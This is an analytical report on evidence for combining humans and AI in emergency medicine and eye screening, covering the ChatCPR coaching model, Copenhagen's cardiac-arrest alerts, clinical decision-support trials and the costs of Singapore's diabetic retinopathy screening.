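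The developers built ChatCPR on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024. They gave it material used to train dispatchers and repeatedly revised its prompts to fix failures they had seen in the general models. Ayers, one of the developers, says in MedCity News' *ChatGPT Wants to Improve Your Health* that they deliberately chose a relatively small, lower-performing model and that the tool could eventually run on a phone without an internet connection. Running on a phone would probably require a smaller model, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes of memory even when heavily compressed.

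| Instructor | Test | Basic steps | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | Simulated emergencies | 90% | 70% |
| ChatCPR | The same simulations | 100% | 100% |
| Dispatchers | 12 recorded calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR | The same 12 calls | 100% | 99% |

ChatCPR's perfect score in the simulations is weak evidence because the developers had revised the tool to fix mistakes that models made in those same scenarios. The recorded calls are a better test because they were separate from those scenarios. The general models also scored slightly higher in simulations than the dispatchers did on real calls, but the two tests are too different to show whether the models or the dispatchers would coach a caller better.

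### Twelve recorded calls

The researchers took public recordings of dispatchers coaching callers through CPR and gave ChatCPR the caller's side. They compared its instructions with the dispatcher's without telling the assessors which was which. An assessor might still have guessed from the wording, because a stressed dispatcher and a language model rarely sound alike.

Among the basic steps, the dispatchers trailed ChatCPR most in checking whether the patient was awake, giving the first compression instructions, and explaining how deep and fast to push. On the full list, they most often failed to send the caller for a defibrillator, mention letting the chest rise, or keep the rescuer properly positioned. ChatCPR missed one item in one call, asking about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order.

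UC San Diego reports that ChatCPR won every head-to-head comparison. If that means all 12 calls, chance is unlikely to explain the result, but it would still be compatible with ChatCPR winning only about three-quarters of similar calls. It's also unclear how typical these calls were. Recordings can become public because of a news story or a lawsuit, for example, and those calls might show unusually good or bad work by dispatchers.

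In every call, the dispatcher had already decided to give CPR instructions. The sample therefore left out arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise, where an AI might help most. It also left out patients who had fainted or had a seizure, whom an AI could harm by recommending CPR too readily. So the comparison doesn't measure ChatCPR's sensitivity or specificity for cardiac arrest.

The callers couldn't respond to ChatCPR, because their words were replies to the dispatcher. ChatCPR therefore never had to handle a caller who misheard it, argued with it or put the phone down to start compressions. The dispatchers had to handle all of this during the call, and some of their omissions may have been sensible. If a caller is already counting compressions aloud at the right speed, explaining the speed again wastes time, but the dispatcher would lose marks on a checklist for leaving it out unless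 the assessors allowed for this.

More complete instructions also take longer to say, but the published scores don't include that time or how soon a caller could start compressions after hearing them. A reminder to let the chest rise can wait until the rescuer is pushing. If the AI gives it beforehand, along with several other details, it could earn a better score while delaying treatment. The larger of the Harvard-led experiments found a similar conflict between accuracy and speed when a clinician supervised ChatGPT.

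Dispatchers also have to find the patient and send an ambulance. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test in which Microsoft's New Bing chatbot played the dispatcher. When the bystander was unsure whether the patient was breathing, the chatbot failed to ask for the address in 5 of 10 runs. ChatCPR is a newer system built for coaching, but a bystander who asks a phone assistant for CPR instructions still needs someone to send help.

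The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* puts ChatCPR on a timeline of CPR breakthroughs with mouth-to-mouth breathing and the public defibrillator. The Center is a resuscitation institute, and its researchers worked on the study. Including ChatCPR seems premature, because the main evidence for it comes from 12 calls in which no caller heard its advice.

### Why keep the dispatcher?

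The developers argue for supporting dispatchers because people doing several jobs under stress forget things, and an AI can remind them. Horvat, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the aim is to "raise the floor of performance" and that human judgement is essential in these situations. Sensible Medicine describes the tool as a possible "coach's coach" and calls human oversight and integration with existing emergency services a necessary first step. Another reason for caution is that American law protects bystanders who attempt CPR in good faith, but it's unclear how far that protection extends to CPR guided by an AI, or to the companies that supply the AI.

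These are reasonable grounds for keeping a dispatcher on the line, but the checklist scores don't directly support them. ChatCPR alone met every basic item and 99 per cent of the full list, so adding a dispatcher could hardly raise the score. The argument for keeping one has to rest on work that the checklists don't cover, such as getting the address, calming the caller or realising that the patient isn't in cardiac arrest.

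Using AI to assist dispatchers looks more plausible than using it to replace them. A dispatcher who read out ChatCPR's suggestions word for word would improve from 85 to 100 per cent on the basics. But dispatchers may not follow good advice, as a Copenhagen trial of an earlier kind of AI showed.

### Copenhagen's alerts

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed the audio of emergency calls and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded the alert without showing it. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019, and its main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests.

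Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests when they saw alerts and 90.5 per cent when they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. With or without alerts, dispatchers took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, about 20 seconds longer than the AI took to raise an alert. When they saw alerts, dispatchers missed 22 arrests that the AI had flagged.

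The trial measured dispatchers alone, the AI alone and the two together, but the conditions were not fully equal. The randomised comparison included only calls that the AI had flagged, so the AI had by definition caught every arrest in it, and the trial can't show how often dispatchers recognise an arrest that the AI misses. Across all 169,049 calls that the system processed, the AI had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers (85.0 against 77.5 per cent) but lower specificity (97.4 against 99.6 per cent). The dispatchers' figures appear to include calls in which they saw an alert, so these figures don't purely reflect dispatchers working alone.

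The lower specificity helps explain why dispatchers might ignore alerts. Only about 0.7 per cent of the calls were cardiac arrests, so even with a small false-alarm rate, fewer than one in five alerts was correct. Dispatchers who have seen many false alerts have good reason to doubt the next one, even though the AI catches more arrests than they do.

Following every alert might still have been worthwhile. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that dispatchers would have recognised another 54 arrests and sent 1,519 more emergency ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That would have increased the number of emergency ambulances sent by only 2.7 per cent. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how busy the ambulances are and how many of the 54 patients would have survived.

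Dispatchers may accept ChatCPR's help more readily than the Copenhagen alert, which challenged their judgement about what was wrong with the patient. A prompt to mention chest recoil only requires a dispatcher who has already recognised the arrest to say one more sentence. But reading prompts could distract dispatchers from the caller, and the 12-call comparison did not test this because it involved no dispatcher reading prompts.

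### A three-arm trial

Research on AI for dispatchers is still limited. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes only three studies on recognising cardiac arrests or getting emergency help to patients sooner.

A three-way comparison could start with simulated calls in which volunteers with no medical training find a manikin on the floor and phone for help. In one arm, a dispatcher would coach them as usual. In another, the dispatcher would also see ChatCPR's suggested instructions. In the third, ChatCPR would speak to the volunteers directly while a dispatcher dealt only with the address and the ambulance. The manikin would record when compressions started, how deep and fast they were, and whether the chest rose fully. In some calls, an actor should play a patient not in cardiac arrest, so that researchers can count unnecessary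 CPR as well as missed arrests.

Randomising dispatchers would be better than randomising individual calls. A dispatcher whom ChatCPR has reminded about chest recoil ten times will probably mention it on the eleventh call without being prompted, which would make the dispatcher-alone arm look better than it should. The researchers would also need to record which suggestions the dispatchers used, to distinguish bad advice from good advice that nobody followed.

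Simulation is particularly useful for the AI-alone arm because coaching works only if the caller hears it and acts on it. Researchers therefore can't test coaching by running the AI silently during real calls, which is how Blomberg and colleagues tested AI alerts in Copenhagen, checking them against the cardiac arrest registry.

In an interview with MedicalResearch.com, the developers call for trials with real callers that measure whether compressions start sooner and more patients survive. They also want to know how panicked people use the tool amid crying and background noise, and whether spoken instructions are enough or some callers need pictures.

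More CPR doesn't guarantee better survival, so studies need to measure survival separately. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that in the HeartRunner trial, sending trained members of the public to cardiac arrests increased bystander CPR and defibrillation but did not significantly improve survival at 30 days. UA.News' *Training of bystanders and rescuers did not improve survival rates*, which summarises a STAT News article, describes a randomised trial in which training dispatchers, ambulance crews and potential bystanders did not improve survival either. The trial's researchers think the benefit may take longer to appear.

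A survival trial would need about 3,500 patients in each arm, or 10,500 across three arms, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in survival from 9 to 11 per cent between two arms. The Copenhagen system processed calls for 1,110 confirmed arrests in 16 months. At that rate, a single service would need more than 12 years, so the trial would have to run in many dispatch centres at once.

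## Computer advice for trained resuscitation teams

A computer can help doctors and nurses treat an emergency patient by reminding them of the next step or recommending a treatment. In simulations, clinicians made more accurate decisions about injured children when a display gave them recommendations, and teams treating a cardiac arrest gave repeat drug doses closer to schedule when headsets prompted them. None of these experiments tested the computer deciding alone, so they can show at most augmentation, meaning that clinicians do better with the computer than without it.

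Most of these tools don't contain a model that has learned from data. The headset system and a phone app for doctors leading a resuscitation follow fixed rules from published guidelines. The display for injured children comes closer to AI, because its risk scores came from Bayesian models, which estimate a probability from the patient's measurements and injuries. But the researchers set its recommendations themselves and deliberately made a quarter of them wrong, so the experiment tested how clinicians respond to AI advice, not how good an AI's advice is.

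### Showing information or recommending a treatment

An information display collects what the team has found so far, highlights abnormal results and shows which are getting worse, but the clinician still has to work out what to do. A recommendation adds advice on treatment, such as whether to transfuse blood. Supporters of information alone expect clinicians to reason for themselves and be less likely to follow wrong advice. But a recommendation is quicker to interpret. One physician said that "medium risk" on a screen would leave them wondering whether the system was recommending treatment.

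*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in 35 clinicians from six American hospital systems, including 22 doctors still in training. The researchers analysed decisions from 34 of them, because one had technical problems. Each participant worked through 12 online cases based on real injured children. A recorded voice gave the ambulance report and examination findings in about 90 seconds. Participants then had 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed blood and whether the child needed neurosurgery. The researchers chose borderline cases. Each decision was yes or no, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

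Participants had no support in three cases, the information display in three, and information plus recommendations in six. The information appeared as the voice spoke, but the recommendations appeared only when it finished.

| Support | Correct, final answer chosen during the report | Correct, final answer chosen afterwards | Odds ratio against no support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% | – |
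| Information | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a right answer with and without support, after adjusting for factors such as the difficulty of the decision. Only the display with recommendations clearly beat no support, but its advantage over the information display was uncertain (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14), so the experiment does not show how much the recommendation itself added.

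The timing of the answers adds to this doubt. When participants settled on an answer during the report, they were right 64 per cent of the time in the recommendation cases and 55 per cent in the information cases, although no recommendation had yet appeared in either. Part of the gap arises because the 64 per cent leaves out 16 people who later corrected a wrong answer, but including them would lower it only to about 61. The rest of the gap could be chance, or participants may have listened more carefully because they expected the computer to give its own answer.

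Neither display significantly changed how long participants took. This is encouraging because in the larger Harvard-led trial, a clinician's supervision of ChatGPT lengthened the scenario. However, in about a third of the decisions with recommendations, participants moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared, so it could not have slowed them down.

Showing the recommendation earlier would reach more people, but the computer would have less information to base it on. In about half of all decisions, participants gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the hospital's first vital signs, but before the examination findings. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues on non-experts under time pressure. People answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding rather than afterwards.

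### Wrong advice and ignored advice

The researchers gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. Of the 102 decisions with incorrect recommendations, participants stayed long enough to see the advice in 71. They answered 36 of those correctly and 34 incorrectly, and ran out of time in one. The incorrect advice did not prompt most of the errors, because in 26 of the 34 participants had chosen the wrong answer before the advice appeared. In only two did they switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and in the other six they gave their first answer after seeing the advice.

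Participants more often failed to use good advice. They saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions and still answered incorrectly in 69. In 51 of these, they had already chosen the wrong answer and kept it. They changed a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 decisions. Automation bias was therefore a smaller problem here than sticking with a first answer.

Mastrianni and colleagues found that whether a recommendation was correct had no significant effect on participants' accuracy. This doesn't show that wrong advice is harmless, because their analysis included decisions that participants made without waiting for the advice. Those who saw the advice were right 65 per cent of the time when it was correct and 51 per cent when it was incorrect. Some of that difference reflects harder questions, because the researchers had placed the wrong recommendations on borderline decisions.

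Anyone who copied every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent, more than the clinicians scored with the display. Similarly, people in the hotel-review experiment improved with AI but did worse than the AI alone. This result is little evidence about real AI, though, because the researchers chose the 75 per cent themselves. To define the correct answers, they used two physicians' agreed judgement from the records on the need for blood, but for neurosurgery they used whether the child had actually received it.

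Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found even wrong advice useful because it "forces me to stop and think". A surgeon who distrusted the system wanted to know how its makers had trained it and whose recommendations it used. Before designing the display, the researchers had surveyed 19 physicians, of whom 17 wanted recommendations but only three wanted to see how well the model performed. Clinicians may not realise they need this information until they disagree with the computer.

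Participants worried less about the information display, which one called "pretty objective". But a display can also mislead by emphasising an unimportant finding or leaving out an important one. The display in this experiment showed which results were abnormal but not which examinations the team still had to do, so an incomplete assessment could look finished.

### Headset guidance in a simulated cardiac arrest

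Guidelines specify much of the treatment for a cardiac arrest and its timing, so a computer can help without learning from data. *Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* (Siebert, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based system called InterFACE-AR at children's hospitals in Geneva and Calgary. One nurse records each event on a tablet, and the system uses the guidelines to work out the next step. The team leader and the nurse preparing drugs see prompts in augmented-reality headsets, and a large screen shows the plan to everyone else.

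The researchers randomised 18 teams (54 participants) to use either InterFACE-AR or the American Heart Association's pocket card, a paper summary of the guidelines. Actors filled the remaining roles, including giving chest compressions. The trial did not include teams working without a guideline aid.

The main outcome was the time to the first dose of epinephrine (adrenaline), a drug that helps restart the heart. Teams with headsets took 97 seconds on average and teams with cards took 114. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with headset teams being anywhere from 51 seconds faster to 17 seconds slower. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 35 seconds, but times varied more than they expected, so with 18 teams it could reliably detect only a difference of nearly a minute or more.

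After the first dose, the guidelines recommend another every three to five minutes. Teams with headsets missed that window in 2 of 19 intervals between doses, compared with 9 of 21 for teams with cards (p = 0.03). A timer that tells people when to give a drug could plausibly have this effect, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The confidence interval for the difference in proportions includes zero. Each team also contributed only about two intervals, so a few disorganised teams could account for most of the nine misses.

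The headset teams also gave repeat doses closer to four minutes apart, deviating by an average of 17 seconds, compared with 50. This measure is less fair because the system used a four-minute timer, while the guidelines accept anything from three to five minutes.

The timing of electric shocks showed how a rule can get in the way of skilled people. The guidelines schedule a shock every two minutes when the heart rhythm calls for one. Teams with headsets deviated from this schedule by 47 seconds on average and teams with cards by 26 seconds, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). Siebert and colleagues explain that experienced teams charge the defibrillator 15 to 20 seconds early so that it is ready on time. InterFACE-AR prompted the shock at two minutes but did not prompt teams to charge beforehand, so the shock came late. The designers could fix this by adding a prompt to charge,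 but they would first have to notice that experts take a step that the written rules leave out.

In *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026) report how demanding participants in the same trial found the task. They measured this with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance and gives a total score from 0 to 100.

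| Role | Difference in workload with InterFACE-AR (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | −15.0 (−27.0 to −4.6) | 0.022 |
| Nurse keeping the record | −13.7 (−26.7 to −0.4) | 0.049 |
| Nurse preparing drugs | −12.8 (−26.4 to 1.0) | 0.098 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the system lowered workload for the first two roles but did not affect it for the third, the nurse preparing drugs. The three reductions in the table are almost the same size, so they don't support such a sharp distinction. The nurse probably benefited too, or else chance explains more of the other two results than their p-values suggest.

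Team leaders reported less mental demand and frustration but more physical demand, perhaps because they had to look around the room to see four holograms. The benefit may not require headsets. In *The use of a cognitive aid app supports guideline-conforming cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, Grundgeiger, Hahn and colleagues (2021) tested an ordinary tablet app with pairs of emergency physicians and nurses. Leaders using the app reported less mental and physical demand than those without it.

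Assessors who watched the videos scored teamwork at 39.2 out of 54 with InterFACE-AR and 35.8 with the card (p = 0.030). Leadership scores were almost identical, at 55.8 and 55.7 out of 61. The assessors could see who was wearing a headset, which might have influenced their scores. Four of the nine leaders with headsets also taught paediatric life support, compared with one of the nine with cards. With so few teams, this difference could easily have affected how well they worked together.

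### What prompts achieve without AI

Hospitals can already give their resuscitation teams a rule-based aid. An AI adviser is useful only if it does better than that aid, so a trial comparing AI with no help is not enough to show that the AI is useful.

Prompts can make a large difference to inexperienced doctors. Senter-Zapata, Neel and colleagues (2024), in *An Advanced Cardiac Life Support Application Improves Performance during Simulated Cardiac Arrest*, randomised 46 doctors in specialist training to lead a simulated cardiac arrest with either a phone app or a pocket card. The app breaks the guidelines into short checklists and yes-or-no questions, runs timers, and gives advice on diagnosing and treating common causes. A large blood clot in the lungs had caused the simulated arrest. Of the 24 doctors with the app, 13 gave the correct clot-dissolving drug, compared with 5 of the 22 with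 cards.

The simulated patient's heart restarted for 50 per cent of the app group and 18 per cent of the card group. The researchers had scripted the recovery to follow the correct drug, so this difference isn't separate evidence that the app saves lives. The app group were also far more likely to put a board under the patient's back (96 against 27 per cent), making compressions more effective. But they were no better at correcting the actors, who were deliberately pressing too slowly and too lightly. Many participants said they had noticed the poor technique but assumed the actors were saving their strength.

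Other studies also found that prompts help, but their estimates of how much differ. *The impact of cognitive aids on resuscitation performance* (Corazza, Fiorese and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 simulation studies of cognitive aids, which are checklists, cards and apps that remind people what to do. In the pooled adult studies, teams with an aid scored 1.16 standard deviations higher on overall performance than teams without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team with an aid would beat about 88 per cent of teams without one.

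That estimate is probably too precise for such varied studies. In direct comparisons, electronic aids outperformed paper aids by 1.87 standard deviations, even though paper aids had the larger advantage over no aid (1.54, compared with 1.00 for electronic aids). The studies used different tasks and scoring systems, and all but two had a high risk of bias. A checklist that reminds people of the steps on the assessor's list will also tend to raise their score, whether or not each step matters to the patient.

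Paper cards may be a weak comparator for new technology. In *Adherence to guideline recommendations in the management of pediatric cardiac arrest*, an observational simulation study, teams using the 2015 version of the paediatric card did not deviate from the guidelines less often, act faster or give better CPR, although they did better on one overall score. If the card helps little, InterFACE-AR's advantage over the card may be close to its advantage over no aid.

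Aids can also distract people from the patient. Senter-Zapata and colleagues write that some aids worsened simulated care by delaying chest compressions. They cite a 2018 paper by Nelson McMillan and colleagues, whose title makes the milder claim that cognitive aids "do not prompt initiation" of CPR. Corazza and colleagues report one study in which teams with an aid interrupted compressions more often and another that raised concerns about unsafe shocks and late drugs, but they don't list late compressions among the harms they found. In the InterFACE-AR trial, teams with headsets started compressions slightly sooner, but the difference was not significant. The danger seems to depend on the aid's design and on whether someone starts compressions before anyone consults it.

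Nobody knows how far these results apply to patients. *Cognitive aids in resuscitation*, by the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, found no studies of cognitive aids in real cardiac arrests, so it relied on evidence from simulations and from the treatment of real injuries.

AI has the most room to help with decisions that fixed rules can't settle. A timer already shows a team when the next dose is due, but a list of possible causes doesn't show which one has stopped this patient's heart. Even with the app, 11 of 24 doctors never gave the drug that the patient needed. A learned model might have identified the clot as the cause from the patient's history and measurements. Researchers could test this by giving every team the same rule-based app and adding the model's diagnosis for half of them.

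Researchers should also test whether the content of the advice matters. Some of Mastrianni and colleagues' participants valued a recommendation because it made them reconsider their decision, but a plain message asking them to check it might do the same. Adding a group that sees only that message would show whether the AI's answer contributes anything beyond the reminder.

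## Singapore's diabetic eye screening: AI as a first filter

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time, so many countries regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. In Singapore, researchers calculated what this screening would cost with human graders, with an AI working alone, and with a triage filter, in which humans check only the photographs that the AI flags. The filter was cheapest, followed by the AI alone. The analysis compares all three approaches, but only on cost, and it assumes that they find the same amount of disease.

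### From photograph to specialist

A technician photographs each eye with a special camera, usually without drops to widen the pupil. A trained grader then checks the photographs for damage. The NHS grades run from no retinopathy, through early and more advanced damage, to proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and can bleed into the eye. Referable retinopathy is damage serious enough to need an eye specialist. People without it return for their next screening.

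A specialist has to examine everyone the grader refers, including people who turn out not to need treatment. In Shanghai, screening costs about $10 a person and the specialist's examination costs $57, according to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 economic analyses. The patient may also have to travel and miss a day's pay.

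Most people in a screening programme don't have referable disease, so a small drop in specificity causes many false referrals. If 7 in 100 people have referable disease, each percentage point of lost specificity sends about 9 more people in every 1,000 screened to a specialist unnecessarily.

### Why removing the graders cost more

Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, used the records of 39,006 patients Singapore's programme screened in 2015. They compared the actual cost of human grading with the simulated costs of full automation and of using AI as a first filter. The accuracy figures below are those Leigh and colleagues list for the model.

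| | Human grading | Full automation | Triage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 81.8% | 99.6% |
| Cost per patient per year | $77 | $66 | $62 |

Using AI as a first filter saved 19 per cent, while full automation saved 14 per cent. Muoio reports in *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading* that Xie and colleagues attributed the difference to false positives. Removing the graders led to more unnecessary specialist visits, which cost more than the programme saved on grading.

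The published figures are enough to reconstruct roughly how this happened. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Screening in Urban China*, put the labour cost of grading in Singapore at $26 a patient. Muoio reports that the filter cut grading costs by 74 per cent, which leaves $6.76. Let v be the cost of a specialist visit, h the share of patients without referable retinopathy, and a the cost of the AI per patient. Referrals of people who do have the disease cancel out, because sensitivity is the same throughout. The $4 gap between full automation and the filter then gives

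v·h·(0.996 − 0.818) − 6.76 = 4

and the $11 gap between human grading and full automation gives

26 − a − v·h·(0.992 − 0.818) = 11

Assuming 7 per cent of patients have referable retinopathy, the estimated cost is about $65 for a specialist visit and about $4.50 a patient for the AI. The breakdown below uses these estimates, which reproduce the published totals, though the model's own inputs may differ.

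| Estimated cost per patient | Human grading | Full automation | Triage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography and other shared costs | $46.40 | $46.40 | $46.40 |
| AI | – | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Human grading | $26.00 | – | $6.80 |
| Specialist visits | $4.60 | $15.10 | $4.30 |
| Total | $77 | $66 | $62 |

Among 1,000 patients, the AI alone would wrongly refer about 169. Having graders check the photographs it flags costs about $6,800 but reduces the false referrals to about 4, which saves nearly $10,800 in specialist visits. The net saving is about $4,000, or $4 a patient.

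Singapore's grading cost of $26 a patient seems high, since Muoio reports that a grader needs only about two minutes per image. It presumably includes overheads as well as wages. But the true figure can't be much lower, because grading must cost at least $20 a patient for a 74 per cent cut to save $15.

The abstract gives the annual saving as $489,000, but a saving of $15 on each of 39,006 patients comes to about $585,000. The published total would match about 32,600 patients. Xie and colleagues also estimate annual savings of $15 million by 2050, when they expect a million people in Singapore to have diabetes. At $15 per person, the programme would have to screen all of them every year to save that much.

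### Wages, fees and missed disease

The filter's advantage depends on what graders and specialists cost. With the other estimates unchanged, the cheapest way of grading changes as follows.

| Cost of grading one patient | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below about $6 | Human grading |
| About $6 to $41 | Triage filter |
| Above about $41 | Full automation |

Using the AI as a filter before human graders costs less than full automation as long as a specialist visit costs more than about 1.6 times as much as grading one patient. Because the choice depends only on this ratio, a country where graders and specialists both cost half as much as in Singapore would rank the two options in the same order. But its graders might be so cheap that it would save money by not using the AI, especially if it had to pay Singapore's price for the software.

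A more specific AI would also weaken the case for the filter. The AI in the model wrongly flagged 18 per cent of healthy patients. If its specificity rose above roughly 93 to 95 per cent, full automation would become cheaper than the filter, because the graders would have too few false referrals to prevent. Several later analyses assume AI specificities of about 98 per cent, so the 2020 result supports human checks only for an AI that raises many false alarms.

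The assumption about sensitivity is harder to defend. Xie and colleagues used a cost-minimisation analysis, which compares only costs and treats health outcomes as equal. But the AI and graders together can match the AI's sensitivity of 89.9 per cent only if the graders never clear a true case that the AI flagged. Since the graders' own sensitivity is also 89.9 per cent, they would have to miss exactly the same cases as the AI.

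If the errors were independent, the filter's sensitivity would be 0.899 × 0.899, or 80.8 per cent. It would miss about 524 of the 2,730 cases of referable retinopathy among the 39,006 patients, instead of 276. The programme would save about $2,400 for each extra missed case. The next screening would catch the disease in some of those patients before it did much harm, but others might lose their sight or never return.

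A cost-minimisation model doesn't account for this loss. Missed cases would appear as savings, since patients who aren't referred don't need a specialist visit, and lower sensitivity would make the filter look about 40 cents a patient cheaper. The human's and the AI's errors probably fall somewhere between identical and independent, but assuming the same sensitivity for all three options favours the filter most. On the published accuracy figures, the filter achieves complementarity because it matches the human and the AI on sensitivity and beats both on specificity, but it wouldn't if its sensitivity were any lower.

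The model also covers only 12 months and leaves out treatment and blindness. Leigh and colleagues rated its limitations as potentially serious, partly for this reason and partly because of the researchers' patent interests.

The AI's savings were measured against a service that was already fairly efficient. Singapore had previously replaced screening by physicians with a system that sent photographs to a central service. *Cost-effectiveness of a National Telemedicine Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program in Singapore* estimates that this change saved the health system S$144 per person with similar QALYs. The AI's savings would have looked much larger compared with screening by physicians, but most of them would have come from sending the photographs to a central service.

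### What Singapore has done since

Singapore has adopted AI for diabetic eye screening but has not, so far, used it as a first filter. SingHealth's *Are Digital Technologies in Medicine Truly More Efficient For Health Economic Outcomes?* (2022) describes the AI system, SELENA+, as being deployed nationwide and able to reduce graders' workload by more than half. But in 2025, Colin Tan, an ophthalmologist who works with the programme, told a conference that human graders were still doing all the grading. According to ADA Meeting News' *Specialists explain how to maximize impact of AI-enabled diabetes-related retinopathy screening*, the programme planned to let the AI clear normal photographs and pass the rest, expected to be about 23 per cent of cases, to graders.

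In August 2026 the change was still a plan. The programme has used SELENA+ since 2020 and screens 120,000 to 200,000 people a year at 23 public clinics, but humans still review the reports, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *RIE项目之一：人工智能眼疾分析系统引入23家综合诊所 每年服务多达20万患者*. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes SELENA+ as already part of a semi-automated national system. Lianhe Zaobao's account is more specific and agrees with Tan's, so the AI probably doesn't yet clear anyone without a human check.

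Lianhe Zaobao reports that the planned change should cut the workload by about half, which is much less than the 77 per cent of cases that would no longer need a grader. Both figures could be right if flagged photographs take a little over three times as long to grade as normal ones. That is plausible, because a grader can quickly dismiss a clearly healthy eye.

The difference could change which option is cheapest. On the estimates above, if the filter cut grading costs by only half, screening would cost about $68 a patient, less than human grading but more than full automation at $66. The filter would be the cheapest option only if it cut grading costs by about 59 per cent or more. A real programme should therefore measure graders' time rather than count the photographs they no longer see.

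In March 2026 Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, said care should be "AI-enhanced, not AI-decided", as CNA's *Singapore to launch AI tool to flag high-risk patients for heart screening* reports. The filter fits that principle for people the AI flags, because a human makes the decision, but the AI alone would decide that the other three-quarters don't need a specialist.

Random human checks of the patients the AI clears would reduce the risk. Retinal Physician describes an English evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in which the AI replaced the first human grader and humans reviewed a random tenth of the cases it had cleared. In Singapore, such checks would add about $2 a patient, leaving the filter slightly cheaper than full automation if it really cut the other grading costs by 74 per cent. Checking a tenth of cleared patients would show how often the AI missed disease, but it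 would find only about a tenth of the missed cases, and the other patients would still go home without a referral.

### Few economic analyses test the combination

Leigh and colleagues reviewed 18 analyses and classed 13 as favourable to AI, three as neutral and two as unfavourable. This is weaker support for combining humans and AI than it sounds. The Singapore model is the only one for which their summary table gives both accuracy and costs for human grading, full automation and AI as a first filter. A few British analyses also studied AI followed by human graders, but most of the others compared AI only with humans.

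Summaries can easily lose this distinction. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* cites studies from Singapore, Australia and the United States for the claim that AI can reduce costs, "particularly when deployed in semi-autonomous workflows". In the table by Leigh and colleagues, neither the Australian analysis nor any of the American ones includes such a workflow. Those analyses can show that AI is cheaper than a human, but not whether adding a human to the AI is worthwhile.

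A study from Guangzhou did use AI as a first filter, but counted only part of the costs. *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach* (2021) used 88,363 photographs from annual check-ups of government employees. The AI graded all of them, and humans regraded 8,975, including those it had flagged and other photographs of the same people. The graders' pay came to $1,544, about 90 per cent less than the estimated $15,202 for grading everything by hand.

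That saving excludes the cost of the AI and of specialist visits. The same method would put the cost of full automation at zero, so Singapore's comparison cannot be repeated. The study population also made the filter look better, because only 12 per cent of the employees had diabetes at the start. Humans had to regrade about 10 per cent of the photographs, less than half the share that Singapore expects. The reported time saving of 76 per cent is lower than the cost saving only because the researchers added 85 hours of computer time to the graders' 55 hours.

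The study's accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. The AI flagged 480 photographs in an earlier set, and graders confirmed 191 of them. The graders also checked 624 other photographs from the same people and a random 1,500 of those that the AI had cleared, and found seven missed cases. The reported sensitivity of 97 per cent is 191 out of 198, so it counts only the missed cases that these checks found.

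However, the random sample contained only about one in 21 of the cleared photographs, so the reported sensitivity may be too high. If all seven misses came from that sample, the AI probably missed about 146 in total, which would put its sensitivity per photograph at only 57 per cent. If they all came from the 624, the reported figure could be about right.

### The same AI against different graders

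Analyses from Thailand, Shanghai and rural China simulated patients over decades, so they could measure health as well as costs. All three compared AI with human grading, but none included AI as a first filter. Another Chinese model covers 270 ways of dividing the work. The table shows how much the ratings of human graders differed between the first three analyses.

| Setting | AI: sensitivity / specificity | Humans: sensitivity / specificity | AI compared with humans |
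|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 95% / 98% | 73.7% / 98.6% | Slightly cheaper, slightly more QALYs |
| Shanghai | 80.5% / 98% | 100% / 100% (assumed) | Cheaper, fewer QALYs |
| Rural China | 90.8% / 98.5% | 96% / 94.7% | Cheaper, slightly more QALYs |

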